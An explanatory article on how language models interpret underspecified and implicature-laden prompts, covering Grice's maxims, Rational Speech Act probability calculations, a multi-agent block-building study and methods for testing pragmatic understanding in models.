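# How language models interpret underspecified, impolite and maxim-violating prompts

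## What is an implicature, and when does a prompt carry one?

An implicature is something a speaker means and conveys without literally saying it. People rely on implicatures all the time when they write to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Suppose a user pastes in a long document and types, "The report is due at five and the summary is still three pages." The message contains a deadline and a page count but no explicit request. Yet almost any colleague would understand that three pages is too long and that the summary needs cutting before five.

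Messages like this one are common. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) annotated 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Among the prompts that requested a task, 37.1% in the 2023 sample and 52.0% in the 2025 sample did not name the action. Part of the rise comes from follow-up messages such as "Try again", which depend on the earlier conversation, but the share also rose among opening messages, from 32.4% to 44.6%. The samples may reflect different populations of users, so the figures don't show that any one person's habits changed. Not every unnamed action is an implicature, either. For example, "to English" typed under a paragraph of French is closer to a shortened sentence than to a hint.

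### The cooperative principle and its maxims

The theory of implicature comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he proposed that talk normally has a purpose both sides accept, and that listeners expect each contribution to be what that purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle.

Grice uses "cooperative" in a technical sense and, as Davies (2000) points out, does not say that conversation is cooperative in the dictionary's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives a hard case: a prosecutor asks whether the defendant was in the bank on the day of the robbery, and the defendant answers, "I took my mother to the hospital that day." The defendant implicates a denial while trying to defeat the prosecutor's purpose. The encyclopedia counts this against Grice, but it is arguably less damaging on Davies's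 narrower reading, since the jury only has to assume that the answer bears on the question.

Grice placed four groups of maxims under the cooperative principle. The maxims of Quantity are to give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. "Book me a table for Friday" gives too little, because the user has left out the time and the number of guests. The maxims of Quality are to say only what one believes and has evidence for. A user who types "Brilliant, just what I asked for" under a reply in the wrong language has said something plainly false and means the opposite. Relation has a single maxim, which is to be relevant. In "My son is seven. How do volcanoes work?" the boy's age is relevant only if the user wants an explanation that would suit him.

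Manner concerns how something is said, which should be clear, brief, orderly and unambiguous. If a user writes "Write some sentences that would pass for an apology to my landlord" instead of "Write an apology to my landlord", the roundabout wording suggests that the user isn't sorry. Grice's example was a reviewer who wrote that Miss X "produced a series of sounds" corresponding closely to the score of "Home Sweet Home", instead of writing that she sang it.

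Grice stated the maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information. He called this too narrow and wanted the scheme to also cover talk that directs other people's actions, which is what most prompts do. He allowed for further maxims, such as "Be polite", that might also generate implicatures.

### Ways of failing a maxim

Grice listed four ways of failing a maxim, and they differ in whether they produce an implicature.

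A speaker may violate a maxim without signaling it. For example, a user may ask for help with "a practice question" without saying that it is from a live exam. The omission may mislead the listener, but the user conveys nothing by it, because the listener has no reason to notice it. A speaker may also opt out openly, as in "I can't tell you what this code is for. Just fix the error." The user has declined to supply the information, so its absence needs no further explanation.

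A speaker may also fail one maxim because meeting it would break another. "Plan a drive that stops at my friend's house. He lives somewhere near Nice" gives less information than the task needs, and the most likely explanation is that the user would have had to guess at anything more exact. The user therefore implicates that they don't know the address. Flouting, the case that interested Grice most, is openly failing a maxim that the speaker could meet. For example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher could say more and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.

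Some implicatures arise without the speaker violating a maxim. If a stranded driver says "I am out of petrol" and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the passer-by implicates that the garage may be open and selling petrol. The message about the report is similar. Its two facts are relevant to each other and to the occasion if we suppose that the writer wants a shorter summary.

Users also fail maxims through carelessness. The user who asked for a table on Friday probably just forgot to give the time. We call a prompt "maxim-violating" if it fails a maxim for any reason, but it flouts the maxim only if the user wants the reader to notice the failure. A system that treated every omission as a flout would repeatedly infer meanings that users didn't intend.

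### Three tests

Grice required that a conversational implicature be calculable, meaning that even if listeners grasp it at once, they must be able to replace the intuition with an argument. The argument draws on the meaning of the words, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both sides share all of this. For the opening prompt, the argument runs roughly as follows. The writer has given a deadline and a page count. I have no reason to think the writer has stopped cooperating. Sending these facts to a writing assistant would be pointless unless the writer thought the summary too long and wanted help with it. The writer knows I can see this and has done nothing to stop me from thinking it. So the writer means that the summary is too long and that they want help with it.

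An implicature is also cancellable, meaning that the speaker or the context can remove it without contradiction. The user could go on, "but leave the length alone, I only want you to check the spelling." Or if the user had earlier asked for a running log of the report's progress, the same sentence would be an entry for the log. The literal meaning can't be cancelled this way, because adding "but the report isn't due at five" would take back the first statement.

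The third test is nondetachability, which means that another wording with the same content normally carries the same implicature. For example, "I have to hand in the report by 5 p.m., and I haven't got the summary below three pages" hints at the same request. Grice made an exception for implicatures that depend on manner. If the user asks plainly for an apology to the landlord, the suggestion of insincerity disappears. Experimenters can add words that cancel a hint, or reword it, and then check whether a model's output changes as the theory predicts.

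The implicature about the summary depends on context, but others come from particular wording and arise in almost any context. For example, "Some of the tests pass" usually conveys that not all of them do. Linguists call this a scalar implicature, in which the use of a weaker word ("some") implies that a stronger one ("all") doesn't apply.

### Presupposition, indirect requests and face

A presupposition is closely related to an implicature, but it is something an utterance takes for granted. "Why does the second function leak memory?" presupposes that the function leaks, and the user cannot easily withdraw that, because the question makes no sense otherwise. Particular words often trigger a presupposition. In "Have you cheated again?", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "again" presupposes earlier cheating, so someone who has never cheated cannot give a straight yes-or-no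 answer.

An indirect request is a request in the form of a question or a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* observes that someone who hears "Could you close the door?" usually closes the door instead of answering "Yes". The message about the report is an indirect request in the form of a statement. Grice's strict definition of implicature covers only cases where a speaker expresses one proposition by stating another, so it excludes anything people convey through questions and commands. Those cases work in much the same way, and many prompts are questions or commands, so a study of prompts needs a wider definition that includes them.

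Face is a person's public self-image, made up of the wish to be approved of and the wish not to be imposed on. In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, a request threatens face because it imposes, so speakers soften it by saying "please" or "could you", or by hinting. Šekrst and Karlić argue that a chatbot has no face to protect, and that people hint to it to save effort. Their counts fit this reading, since indirect requests became more common between the two samples while the share of requests with polite or sociable wording fell from 16.2% to 10.9%.

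### Meaning something and merely showing it

A prompt can also reveal things that its writer never meant to convey. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) distinguishes two uses of the word "mean". If spots on the skin mean measles, the patient has measles, and nobody meant anything by the spots. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but the conductor meant to convey this and may have been mistaken.

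Grice argued that a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends it to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. Getting someone to believe something is therefore not enough. A murderer who leaves B's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to suspect B, but does not mean by it that B is guilty, because the plan works only if the intention stays hidden. Even an open intention may not be enough. If I show Mr X a photograph of his wife with another man, he will draw his conclusion whatever he thinks I intend. If I draw him a picture of the same scene, I can mean something by it, because it will affect him only if he thinks I am informing him and not just doodling.

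The prompt "plese sumarise this asap" shows the difference between what a user means to convey and what the prompt is only evidence of. The user wrote "asap" to convey urgency. The spelling mistakes may also be evidence of hurry, or of a small keyboard, or of a writer whose first language is not English, but the user did not make them to communicate any of this. The same feature can be deliberate in one case and unintended in another. Grice remarks that a speaker may pile up assurances without design, in which case the listener may begin to doubt the speaker's certainty, or by design, in which case the speaker is hinting that the matter is open to dispute.

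Grice also required that recognising the speaker's intention give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause the response. He imagined a person who blushes whenever they hear a certain grunt, knowing that Grice wants them to blush. Grice thought the grunt still means nothing, because it fails this condition. Something similar may happen when a misspelling or a stray phrase changes a model's answer. If a word or style changes the output whatever the user means by it, it is a surface cue, and its effect doesn't prove that the model has recognised a meaning.

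### A rival theory, and an objection to both

The main rival to Grice's account is Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, which replaces the maxims with the single idea of relevance. An utterance is more relevant the more it improves the hearer's knowledge, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. To a patient with influenza, "You have the flu" is more relevant than "You are ill", because it tells the patient more. It is also more relevant than "You have the flu or 29 is the square root of 843", which tells the patient no more and takes longer to work out. Speakers invite the assumption that what they say is worth the effort. Hearers consider the easiest interpretations first and stop at the first one that satisfies that assumption. For the message about the report, they would plausibly stop at "shorten the summary".

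Critics object that principles of this kind predict too many implicatures. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone says "Some athletes smoke" and implicates that not all do. The textbook explanation is that the speaker would have made the stronger statement if it were true. But "Several athletes smoke" and "13% of all athletes smoke" are also stronger, and listeners do not infer that those are false. The explanation seems to work only because we already know which implicature to expect. Relevance theory has a similar problem, since nobody has found a way to measure the gain in knowledge or the effort. *The Gricean Maxims in NLP* (Krause and Vossen, 2024) also cites research in Indonesia, Nigeria and Morocco suggesting that the maxims may need adapting to local norms.

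The same objection applies to the opening prompt. The user may want the summary on one page, advice on what to drop, or a note asking the boss for more time, and any of these would make the message relevant. Grice accepted that an implicature may be indeterminate in this way, because the list of possible explanations can be open-ended. The philosopher Wayne Davis concludes, more radically, that hearers rely largely on having met similar hints before and on knowing something about the speaker. If he is right, a system might learn many implicatures from examples of use without deriving any of them from a principle.

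### Implicating something to a model

Language models learn from examples of use. The University of Reading's *Can language models like ChatGPT use words meaningfully?* explains that a model first processes huge bodies of text and learns to predict missing words. In chatbots, the task is usually to predict the next word. After this stage, the model can continue a text but is not yet a dependable assistant. In post-training, developers train it on example answers, adjust it towards the answers people prefer when shown several, and reward it for results such as code that passes its tests. People are likely to prefer an answer that gives the asker what they wanted, so post-training can reward a model for responding to hints even if nobody ever mentions a maxim to it.

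People disagree about whether chatbots understand anything, which seems at first to cast doubt on whether a prompt can carry an implicature at all. In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly told a chatbot that had asked about a film, "I was delighted when the credits started rolling!" The chatbot replied as if this were a bad review. But on Connolly's reading of Grice, an implicature requires the audience to presume that the speaker is cooperating and to suppose that the speaker holds the implied belief. If a chatbot has no beliefs, it can do neither, so it would be unable to grasp an implicature, and a person would be unable to make one to it. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, also finds Grice's framework too closely tied to humans, and prefers models that treat interpretation as calculating probabilities.

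The conclusion about the human side doesn't follow from what Grice wrote. His 1975 definition requires that the speaker is to be presumed cooperative and thinks the hearer can work out what is meant, but it doesn't require the hearer to succeed. His 1957 paper sets a weaker condition, that the speaker assume some chance that the audience will recognise the intention. Davis notes that people can even implicate things in a private diary. So a user who types the message about the report, expecting the model to take the hint, has implicated a request even if the model replies with a remark about deadlines.

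The user's expectation may be wrong. In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard recalls how readily people believed that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked by matching patterns in their words, understood them. Those people could implicate things to ELIZA, but ELIZA had no means of working out what they implicated. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how a given model responds when a user implicates something.

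A model may correctly say what a prompt means when asked, but still act on the literal wording when it receives the prompt as an instruction. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found a related gap between the intent that models represent internally and how they respond. Kwon trained a simple classifier on the internal states of six models to detect whether the sender of a message wanted recognition or evaluation. The classifier detected the intent in all six, independently of surface wording, but three of the models failed to act on it by default. For instance, they answered a person who shared a finished project with a critique of the code.

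## Where does pragmatic theory predict that a prompt will be misunderstood?

Grice explained how a listener can work out an implicature, but not how confident the listener should be in the result. This makes it hard to predict which prompts a language model will misread. The Rational Speech Act model, which cognitive scientists developed in the 2010s, expresses Grice's reasoning in terms of probabilities. In this model, a listener infers what a speaker means by considering why they chose one wording over the available alternatives. The inference depends on what the listener assumes about the speaker, so the theory predicts misreadings where a language model's assumptions about the user are wrong.

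### The Rational Speech Act model

Goodman and Frank's *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* builds the model from three parts: a listener who takes words literally, a speaker who anticipates that listener, and a second listener who reasons about that speaker.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to "sort the list" without saying whether the order should be ascending or descending. Most people who want a list sorted want it ascending, so the assistant starts with a probability of 0.8 for ascending and 0.2 for descending. These starting probabilities are the prior. The user could have typed either "sort the list", which fits both orders, or "sort the list descending", which fits only descending order.

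The literal listener, L₀, knows what the words mean and what people usually want:

L₀(m | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(m) × P(m)

Here m is a meaning, P(m) is its prior probability, and u is an utterance. ⟦u⟧(m) is 1 if the words fit the meaning and 0 if they don't. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we calculate the right-hand side for each meaning and then scale the results to add up to 1. "Sort the list" fits both meanings, so the literal listener keeps the prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. "Sort the list descending" raises the probability of descending order to 1.

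The speaker, S₁, prefers wordings that would lead the literal listener to the right meaning, but also wants to save effort:

S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(m | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the cost of the utterance. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), for example, uses a fixed cost for each word. The speaker's rationality, α, is how reliably they pick the best option. When α is 1, the formula reduces to L₀(m | u) multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the cost rises. Let the short form have a weight of 1 and the longer form a weight of 0.5.

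A user who wants descending order then scores the short form at 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the long form at 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing the short form's score by the total gives a probability of 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, that they type the short form. A user who wants ascending order can only choose the short form, so they type it with probability 1.

The pragmatic listener, L₁, combines these choices with the prior:

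L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

| What the user wants | Prior | Chance of typing "sort the list" | Product | Probability after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.93 |
| Descending | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.057 | 0.07 |

The probability that the user wants ascending order has risen from 0.80 to about 0.93, although the user mentioned no order. The odds of ascending order start at 4 to 1. A user who wants ascending order is 3.5 times as likely to type the short form as a user who wants descending order, so the odds rise to 4 × 3.5, or 14 to 1. The listener can go wrong by starting with the wrong odds or by misjudging how much more likely one user was than the other to choose those words.

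*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) shows how the speaker's formula corresponds to Grice's maxims. The formula multiplies whether an utterance is true (Quality), how much it rules out (Quantity) and how little effort it takes (Manner). Relation needs an extra term, which Goodman and Frank supply by giving the speaker a topic and counting only information relevant to it.

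The figure of 0.93 depends on details that the theory leaves open. Scontras and colleagues usually have the literal listener treat all meanings as equally likely and add the prior only at the last step, which would give 0.89 here. Raising α from 1 to 4 gives 0.99. As *Colors in Context* (2017) explains, the more reliably a speaker is assumed to choose the best wording, the more a listener reads into any departure from it. *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) objects that models of this kind are highly sensitive to their starting assumptions. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the shift more reliably than its size.

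At the next level of reasoning, a speaker who anticipated the pragmatic listener would be even less likely to use the short form for descending order, and a listener who reasoned about that speaker would assign ascending order a probability of 0.97. According to Goodman and Frank, the evidence that people reason this deeply is mixed. In one study they cite, about 15% of participants showed signs of doing so.

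The theory describes which conclusion a listener should reach, not how a person or program reaches it. A language model might behave like the pragmatic listener without calculating any of this. It might instead behave like the literal listener, in which case it would stay at 0.80 on "sort the list" and miss most hints.

### From silence to the default

The probability of the default order rises from 0.80 to 0.93 because a user who didn't ask for anything unusual probably wants the usual thing. People constantly rely on this inference from silence, since nobody lists every option they are not choosing. It also affects whether an assistant should ask a clarifying question. Suppose an assistant asks whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A literal listener would ask about the order, because its chance of error is 20%. A pragmatic listener would put the chance at about 7% and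 sort the list without asking.

That is the better choice if the user thought about the order and left it out. But suppose the user didn't know that order mattered. They may not have noticed that the program they are preparing the file for reads the largest value first. They would have typed "sort the list" whichever order they needed. Both entries in the table's third column then become 1, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and the right probability for ascending is still 0.80. An assistant that reports 0.93 is overconfident, because that figure implies an error for about one such user in 15 when the actual rate is one in five.

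"Save this spreadsheet as a CSV" is a more realistic case. CSV files can separate values with commas or semicolons, but many people don't know there is a choice. If these users don't specify a separator, an assistant would be wrong to infer that they prefer commas.

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, showed that people allow for this kind of ignorance when they know about it. Fifty participants read stories such as one about Laura, whose company receives letters that almost always contain checks. Three letters arrive, and Laura says how many she has looked at and adds, "Some of the letters have checks inside." Participants then divided $100 in bets among the possible numbers of checks. When Laura had looked at all three letters, they bet less on three checks than on two, so they took "some" to mean "not all". When she had looked at only one or two, this difference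 disappeared. The main analysis excluded trials in which participants did not judge Laura's knowledge as intended.

A second experiment replaced "some" with numbers. If Laura had opened two of the three letters and reported that one contained a check, participants bet more on one check than on three, but not significantly more on one than on two. The model predicts this result, because the unopened letter might contain a check, but one of the letters Laura opened did not. Unlike the user in the sorting example, who never considered the alternative, Laura knew the word "all" but lacked the evidence to use it. In both cases, the listener can infer less from the omission than if the speaker had been fully informed.

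A listener rarely knows what type of speaker they are dealing with. Goodman and Frank describe an extended model in which the listener infers the meaning and the type of speaker together. If the assistant considers it equally likely that the user knew or didn't know about the choice, the probability of ascending is 0.86. An assistant can therefore use a user's silence as evidence without assuming that every user is an expert.

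### When the listener has the wrong speaker in mind

The user and the assistant may also have different expectations about what is normal. Someone who runs a quiz league and nearly always wants the highest score first would use "sort the list" to mean descending order, and would add a word only if they wanted ascending. By the same calculation, with "sort the list ascending" as the longer alternative, an assistant that shared this expectation would give descending order a probability of 0.93. An assistant with the original prior gives it 0.07. Pragmatic reasoning makes the error worse, since the literal listener would have given descending order 0.20.

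"Remind me on 03/04" means 3 April to a user in London and 4 March to one in Chicago, and neither is likely to think the date needs spelling out. Expectations about tone vary too, so a request that seems curt in one culture may be ordinarily polite in another. A language model learns many of its defaults from text, where the most common choice may not be the one a particular user would make. Gvoždiak cites work by McCoy and colleagues showing that models do better when the correct output is a probable piece of text, even on tasks with only one right answer. So an assistant may favor a default because it is common in the training data, without having inferred anything from what the user left unsaid.

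An assistant may also misread a user who is terse to save effort. Someone who types "hotel lisbon 12-14 june" on a phone while walking has left out the number of guests, the budget and the area. They may have omitted the number of guests because one is the obvious default, but they may have omitted the other details only because typing is awkward. In the sorting example, suppose typing is so awkward that the longer form has a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5. A user who wants descending order then chooses the short form two times in three, and the correct probability for ascending is 0.86. An assistant that still assumes a weight of 0.5 will calculate 0.93.

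When people interpret an utterance, they consider how much effort it took the speaker. Goodman and Frank describe an experiment that varied how quickly a speaker could type on an on-screen keyboard, and participants' interpretations changed as the model predicted. A chatbot usually can't see how hard typing is for the user.

A prompt may lack the surroundings that make short requests clear between people. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that treats an instruction as a brief summary of a longer plan. In one of the paper's household simulations, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives. The assistant can infer from the plates how many are needed. It identified people's goals more accurately than a system that followed instructions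 literally, and than GPT-4V, a 2023 model that could read images. If the assistant had received only the typed request, it would have had to guess the number.

Pasted text breaks a different assumption, that the user chose the words. Suppose a teacher copies "Sort the list. (2 marks)" from a worksheet and asks for the answer. The worksheet was for pupils who had just read a chapter on descending order, so it didn't need to specify the order. The teacher would have pasted the same line whichever order the answer required. The wording therefore gives no evidence about the order, and the assistant should keep its prior of 0.80 unless it can see the chapter. The same applies to form letters, error reports and prompts that a user saved for an earlier job.

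The assistant may also compare the prompt with the wrong alternatives. In the sorting example, if the listener's alternatives also include "sort the list ascending", with the same half weight, the probability of ascending falls from 0.93 to 0.90, because a user who wants ascending order no longer has to use the short form.

Failing to consider a possible meaning of a prompt does more damage than failing to consider an alternative wording. A user who writes "Sort these support tickets" might mean by urgency. An assistant that considers only ascending and descending ticket numbers gives urgency a prior probability of zero. Zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so reasoning about the wording cannot recover the intended meaning. A human reader might not think of urgency either, but someone who handles support tickets for a living almost certainly would.

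In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) tested how well language models propose alternatives and evaluate them. They placed the models inside larger programs that carried out the remaining steps by fixed rules. The models reliably proposed suitable alternatives but were weaker at evaluating them, where they did better at intuitive judgments than at applying formal or theoretical measures. This suggests that a model might often think of the right meaning and still misjudge how well it explains the prompt. However, the tests used simple prompting, and proposing alternatives on request is easier than thinking of them unprompted while answering a user.

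Finally, the assistant may treat an accidental feature as deliberate. "Please get the list into a sorted state" is an odd way to ask for sorting. Jacob and colleagues give the example "I got the car to start", which suggests trouble that "I started the car" does not. A listener who applies this pattern will look for something unusual about the sorting, although the user may only have translated a phrase from another language. The basic Rational Speech Act model doesn't predict this mistake. If two wordings fit exactly the same meanings, the longer one takes the same extra effort whether the user wants ascending or descending order, so the listener learns nothing from it. Jacob and colleagues note that the model needs substantial changes before it links long wording with rare meanings. Their own model makes that link directly, so it would wrongly assign an unusual meaning to the translated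 phrase.

### Which failures can a listener repair?

In most of these cases, the user's words are true and relevant, but the assistant infers too much from them. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) extends the question to all four maxims, using language models that have to cooperate while each knows something the others don't. The paper uses "flouting" more broadly than Grice did, to mean any failure to follow a maxim, including accidental mistakes and omissions, so the study does not test whether models recognize deliberate hints.

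They define a fully actionable instruction by two conditions. The first is that everything the instruction asserts must be true according to the speaker's private information, and at least one part of it must not already be true of the shared situation. The second requires this fraction to equal 1:

|φ(u) ∩ φ(d)| / |φ(u) ∪ (φ(d) \ φ(w))|

φ(u) is the set of claims that the instruction can be read as making, φ(d) is what the speaker privately knows, and φ(w) is what is already true of the shared situation. The top of the fraction counts the claims that match the speaker's knowledge. The bottom counts every claim the instruction could be making, together with everything the speaker knows that the shared situation does not yet reflect. Extra false readings and omitted facts both push the fraction below 1.

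VanderHoeven and colleagues argue that Quality and Relation failures violate the first condition, so no valid action corresponds to the instruction. They predict failed moves in these cases. Quantity and Manner failures violate the second condition, which is a matter of degree. The listener may still find something to do, so the predicted result is a legal but wrong move.

Much of the theorem follows from how the paper defines the maxims. It defines Quality as asserting only what the speaker's information supports, and Relation as asserting something not already settled. Together, these restate the first condition. Quantity is defined to forbid padding and omission, which the second condition measures.

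The definitions also blur the distinction that the prediction depends on. The paper treats padding as adding a claim that the speaker's information doesn't support, but such a claim also violates Quality. True but unnecessary words don't lower the fraction. An ambiguous instruction meets both conditions if all its readings are true, and if one reading is false, it fails the first condition, just as a false statement does. The second condition is also very strict. If a speaker knows about two missing blocks and gives a perfect instruction for one, the fraction is below 1 because the instruction doesn't mention the other.

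The theorem alone doesn't establish that false instructions will produce failed moves and unclear ones will produce wrong moves, since a false instruction can easily describe a legal move. The prediction also assumes that a capable listener can pick the true part out of an unclear message but cannot repair a false one. That assumption is plausible, and the experiment partly tests it.

### The block-building experiment

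In the experiment, three Directors each saw one side of a target structure made of Lego blocks. They gave instructions to a Builder, who could see the board but not the target. Language models played all four roles in a text-only simulation. On each turn the Builder chose one Director's message, then placed a block, removed one, or asked for clarification. A move failed if it broke the rules, for example by placing a block with nothing underneath. Games lasted 20 turns and used 20 test structures, some of them already partly built.

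The task itself was not too hard for a Builder working alone. With all three views and a list of suitable moves, it finished with more than 92% of the blocks correct, a gain of about 63 percentage points over the start of the game. When Directors gave the instructions but everyone could still see all the views, the gain fell to 10 points with GPT-4.1-mini and 16 with GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models. Hiding the views reduced it further, to 5.8 points with GPT-4.1-mini Directors and 7.9 with GPT-5.4-mini Directors, when the Builder was GPT-4.1-mini with a tool for previewing moves. Most of the loss therefore appeared once instructions had to pass between models, before any information was hidden. However, the list of suitable moves also gave the lone Builder an advantage.

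Prompting the Builder to think about the maxims raised the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points with GPT-4.1-mini Directors, a borderline statistically significant result. It made little difference with GPT-5.4-mini Directors, and it didn't help without the preview tool.

To study the maxims separately, VanderHoeven and colleagues added Directors based on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They had trained some of these Directors to give more useful instructions. Correctness scores in the table range from 0 for a failed move to 6 for a move that fits the target and the Directors' views.

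| Maxim and measure | GPT-4.1-mini as Builder | GPT-5.4-mini as Builder |
|---|---|---|
| Relation: successful moves, maxim kept / failed | 73.1% / 48.1% | 82.1% / 65.1% |
| Manner: successful removals, maxim kept / failed | 100% / 98.1% | 98.7% / 98.9% |
| Manner: mean correctness, maxim kept / failed | 4.67 / 4.47 | 4.45 / 4.50 |
| Quantity: correlation of message length with correctness | −0.008 | −0.008 |
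| Quality: correlation of accurate details with correctness | 0.062 | 0.068 |

The maxim of Relation gives the clearest support for the prediction. A Relation failure occurred when the Builder followed a Director whose side of the structure was already complete. In these cases, the success rate of moves was 25 points lower for one Builder and 17 points lower for the other. Part of this drop may be mechanical, since a finished wall has little room for another legal block.

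The evidence on Manner supports only half of the prediction. The measure was whether a Director gave two instructions in one message. The resulting moves rarely failed, as predicted, but contrary to the prediction, they were not noticeably less correct. Both Builders seem to have handled this kind of ambiguity well, but two clear instructions in one message may be a milder test than one instruction with two meanings.

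The main measure of Quantity was message length, which the theorem doesn't penalize if the extra words are true. Very long messages from the untrained Qwen model, up to 601 words, tended to coincide with more failed moves by the GPT-4.1-mini Builder. Across all Directors, however, length had almost no relationship with correctness. VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude in an appendix that what a message leaves out matters more than how short it is.

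The Quality result is statistically significant but small. It also depends on a language model's judgment of whether each Director described the block, its size and its layer accurately. Two judge models differed widely on the layer. For one trained Qwen Director, GPT-4.1-mini rated the layer correct in about 90% of messages and GPT-5.4-mini in only 49%.

VanderHoeven and colleagues rank the failures by severity as Quality, Relation, Quantity and Manner. They base this order on statistical significance, which depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the effect. Relation, which they rank second, produced the largest measured drop in success.

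The comparison between the two Builders is the most direct evidence on whether a better listener can repair a bad instruction. GPT-5.4-mini, the stronger Builder, usually found a legal move, but it was hardly more likely than GPT-4.1-mini to make a fully correct one. Across the experiments, 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's moves fell in the lowest score band, which covers failed moves and requests for clarification, compared with 23% for GPT-4.1-mini. The shares in the highest band were 25.8% and 24.7%. This also counts against a simple link between false instructions and failed moves, because a capable listener can turn a false instruction into a legal move that the speaker's information doesn't support.

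## How can one tell whether a model responds to implied meaning or to wording?

Suppose a user writes, "The report is due at five and the summary is still three pages," and a model shortens the summary. The model may have recognized the hint. Or it may have learned to cut text whenever a message mentions a deadline and a page count, in which case it would shorten the summary even for a user who was happy with three pages. An experimenter can't tell which from one output, and so has to vary the meaning and the wording separately.

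The result can also depend on how the experimenter measures the model's interpretation.

### Asking, reading probabilities and watching

The simplest method is to show the model a message and ask what the user wants, or ask it to choose among several interpretations. Linguists call such questions metalinguistic because they are about language.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so an experimenter can also compare the probabilities of two interpretations without asking the model to choose between them. Companies often don't reveal these probabilities, but the experimenter can estimate them by running the same prompt many times. Finally, the experimenter can send the message as an ordinary prompt and see how the model responds, for example whether it shortens the summary.

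Asking a model what a sentence implies and reading the probabilities it assigns can give different results, even for a single word. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) compared the two methods on 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "good" and "excellent", with 100 sentences for each pair. Cho checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to "The movie is not excellent" or "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". Cho also asked the model, in three different wordings, whether one can conclude from "The movie is good" that the movie is not excellent. The models were small versions of Flan-T5 and Qwen2, with at most 7 billion parameters.

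Models' probabilities and their choices between listed interpretations were at most weakly correlated, with coefficients from −0.15 to 0.27. The Qwen2 models' probabilities rarely favored the implicature, but when the prompt listed both interpretations, these models often chose it almost every time.

Both measures have confounds. Someone who has just called a movie good rarely adds that it isn't excellent, so that sentence may be an unlikely continuation even for a reader who draws the inference. It also contains an extra word, which tends to lower its probability. The problem with asking the model is that Cho's prompts list the implicature as option 1, so a model that picks "1" regardless of content would get a perfect score. Two of the Qwen2 models behaved as if they did this. They chose the implicature equally often for every pair of words, whereas people infer "not all" from "some" much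 more readily than "not hot" from "warm".

A model can judge responses well but respond poorly itself. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared how well models do each. For example, a good answer to "How old is the current king of France?" points out that there is no such king. Across 14 models and three kinds of task, many models were better at judging responses than at producing them, and a correct judgment of an item did not reliably predict a good response to it. At least for questions with false assumptions, part of the gap comes from the study's design, because the judging prompt stated the false assumption, while a model answering the question had to notice it unaided.

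### From yes-or-no hints to changing contexts

Early tests of conversational hints mainly compared the probabilities a model assigned to different interpretations. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, collected 600 short exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party, and he answers, "I have to work." The experimenters added "which means no" to one copy of the text and "which means yes" to another. A model passed if it assigned the correct version a higher probability. They put every exchange into six templates to check that the results didn't depend on one phrasing.

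People averaged 86.2%, and guessing would give 50%. Models that had only learned to predict text scored between 51% and 61% without examples. GPT-4 scored 82%, and 86.5% when the prompt contained five examples with the reasoning written out. The comparison between models mixes two measures, because the experimenters couldn't get GPT-4's probabilities and recorded its answers instead.

Ruis and colleagues also found that a low score may have little to do with a model's ability to interpret hints. A Cohere model's score rose from 60% to 73% after it saw one worked example, and its performance didn't fall when they gave the examples random labels. The model had apparently learned the answer format from the example, not how to interpret a reply.

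This test has since become easy. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, reran it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which scored about 80% without examples, close to GPT-4's score. However, newer models' training data may include the published exchanges. Recent benchmarks are harder and vary the context, withdraw the implicature, or require the model to act on it.

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question fixed and changes who asks it and when. A stern father who asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a game means that she should stop and do it. A panicked student who asks her classmates the same question implies that she hasn't finished hers. A teaching assistant who asks it after posting the wrong assignment may be expressing regret. The model picks one of five interpretations, and the wrong ones fit the same question in other contexts,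 so the model can't identify the answer from the question's wording alone. It could still match words in the context to words in the answer, such as "gaming" in the father's scene to "stop playing", without considering why he asked.

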